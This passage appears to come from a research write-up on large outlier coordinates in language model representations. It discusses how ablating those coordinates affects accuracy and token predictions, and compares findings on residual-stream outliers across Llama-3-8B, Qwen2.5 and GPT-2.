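Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In most models, the large coordinates raise the logits of common tokens such as "the". Without these coordinates, seven of the eight models predicted a wider range of tokens.

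This is consistent with Timkey and van Schijndel, who claimed only that the coordinates matter less to predictions than to similarity. Llama-3-8B keeps most of its accuracy without its 12 large coordinates. Setting a coordinate to zero also removes its average value, which acts like a fixed bias toward common tokens. That average cancels in the difference between two states, so the accuracy figures don't measure how much the coordinates matter when comparing states. Mean ablation would be a better test, because it removes only the variation.

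Such coordinates distort distances by different amounts depending on the model, the layer and the tokens. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that extreme values in the residual stream appear in early layers, persist through the middle layers and shrink in the last ones, mostly at starting tokens and tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the coordinate with the largest variance accounted for about 9% of the total variance on average, and between 1% and 17% in individual models.

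*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two directions explain 50% to 90% of the variance at some depths in Qwen2.5-1.5B and GPT-2 models, whereas in Llama-3-8B it takes hundreds at every depth. It also reports no values above about 40 in Llama-3-8B, although other studies found massive activations at the first token in Llama models. This discrepancy could arise if the paper's sample left out the first token.
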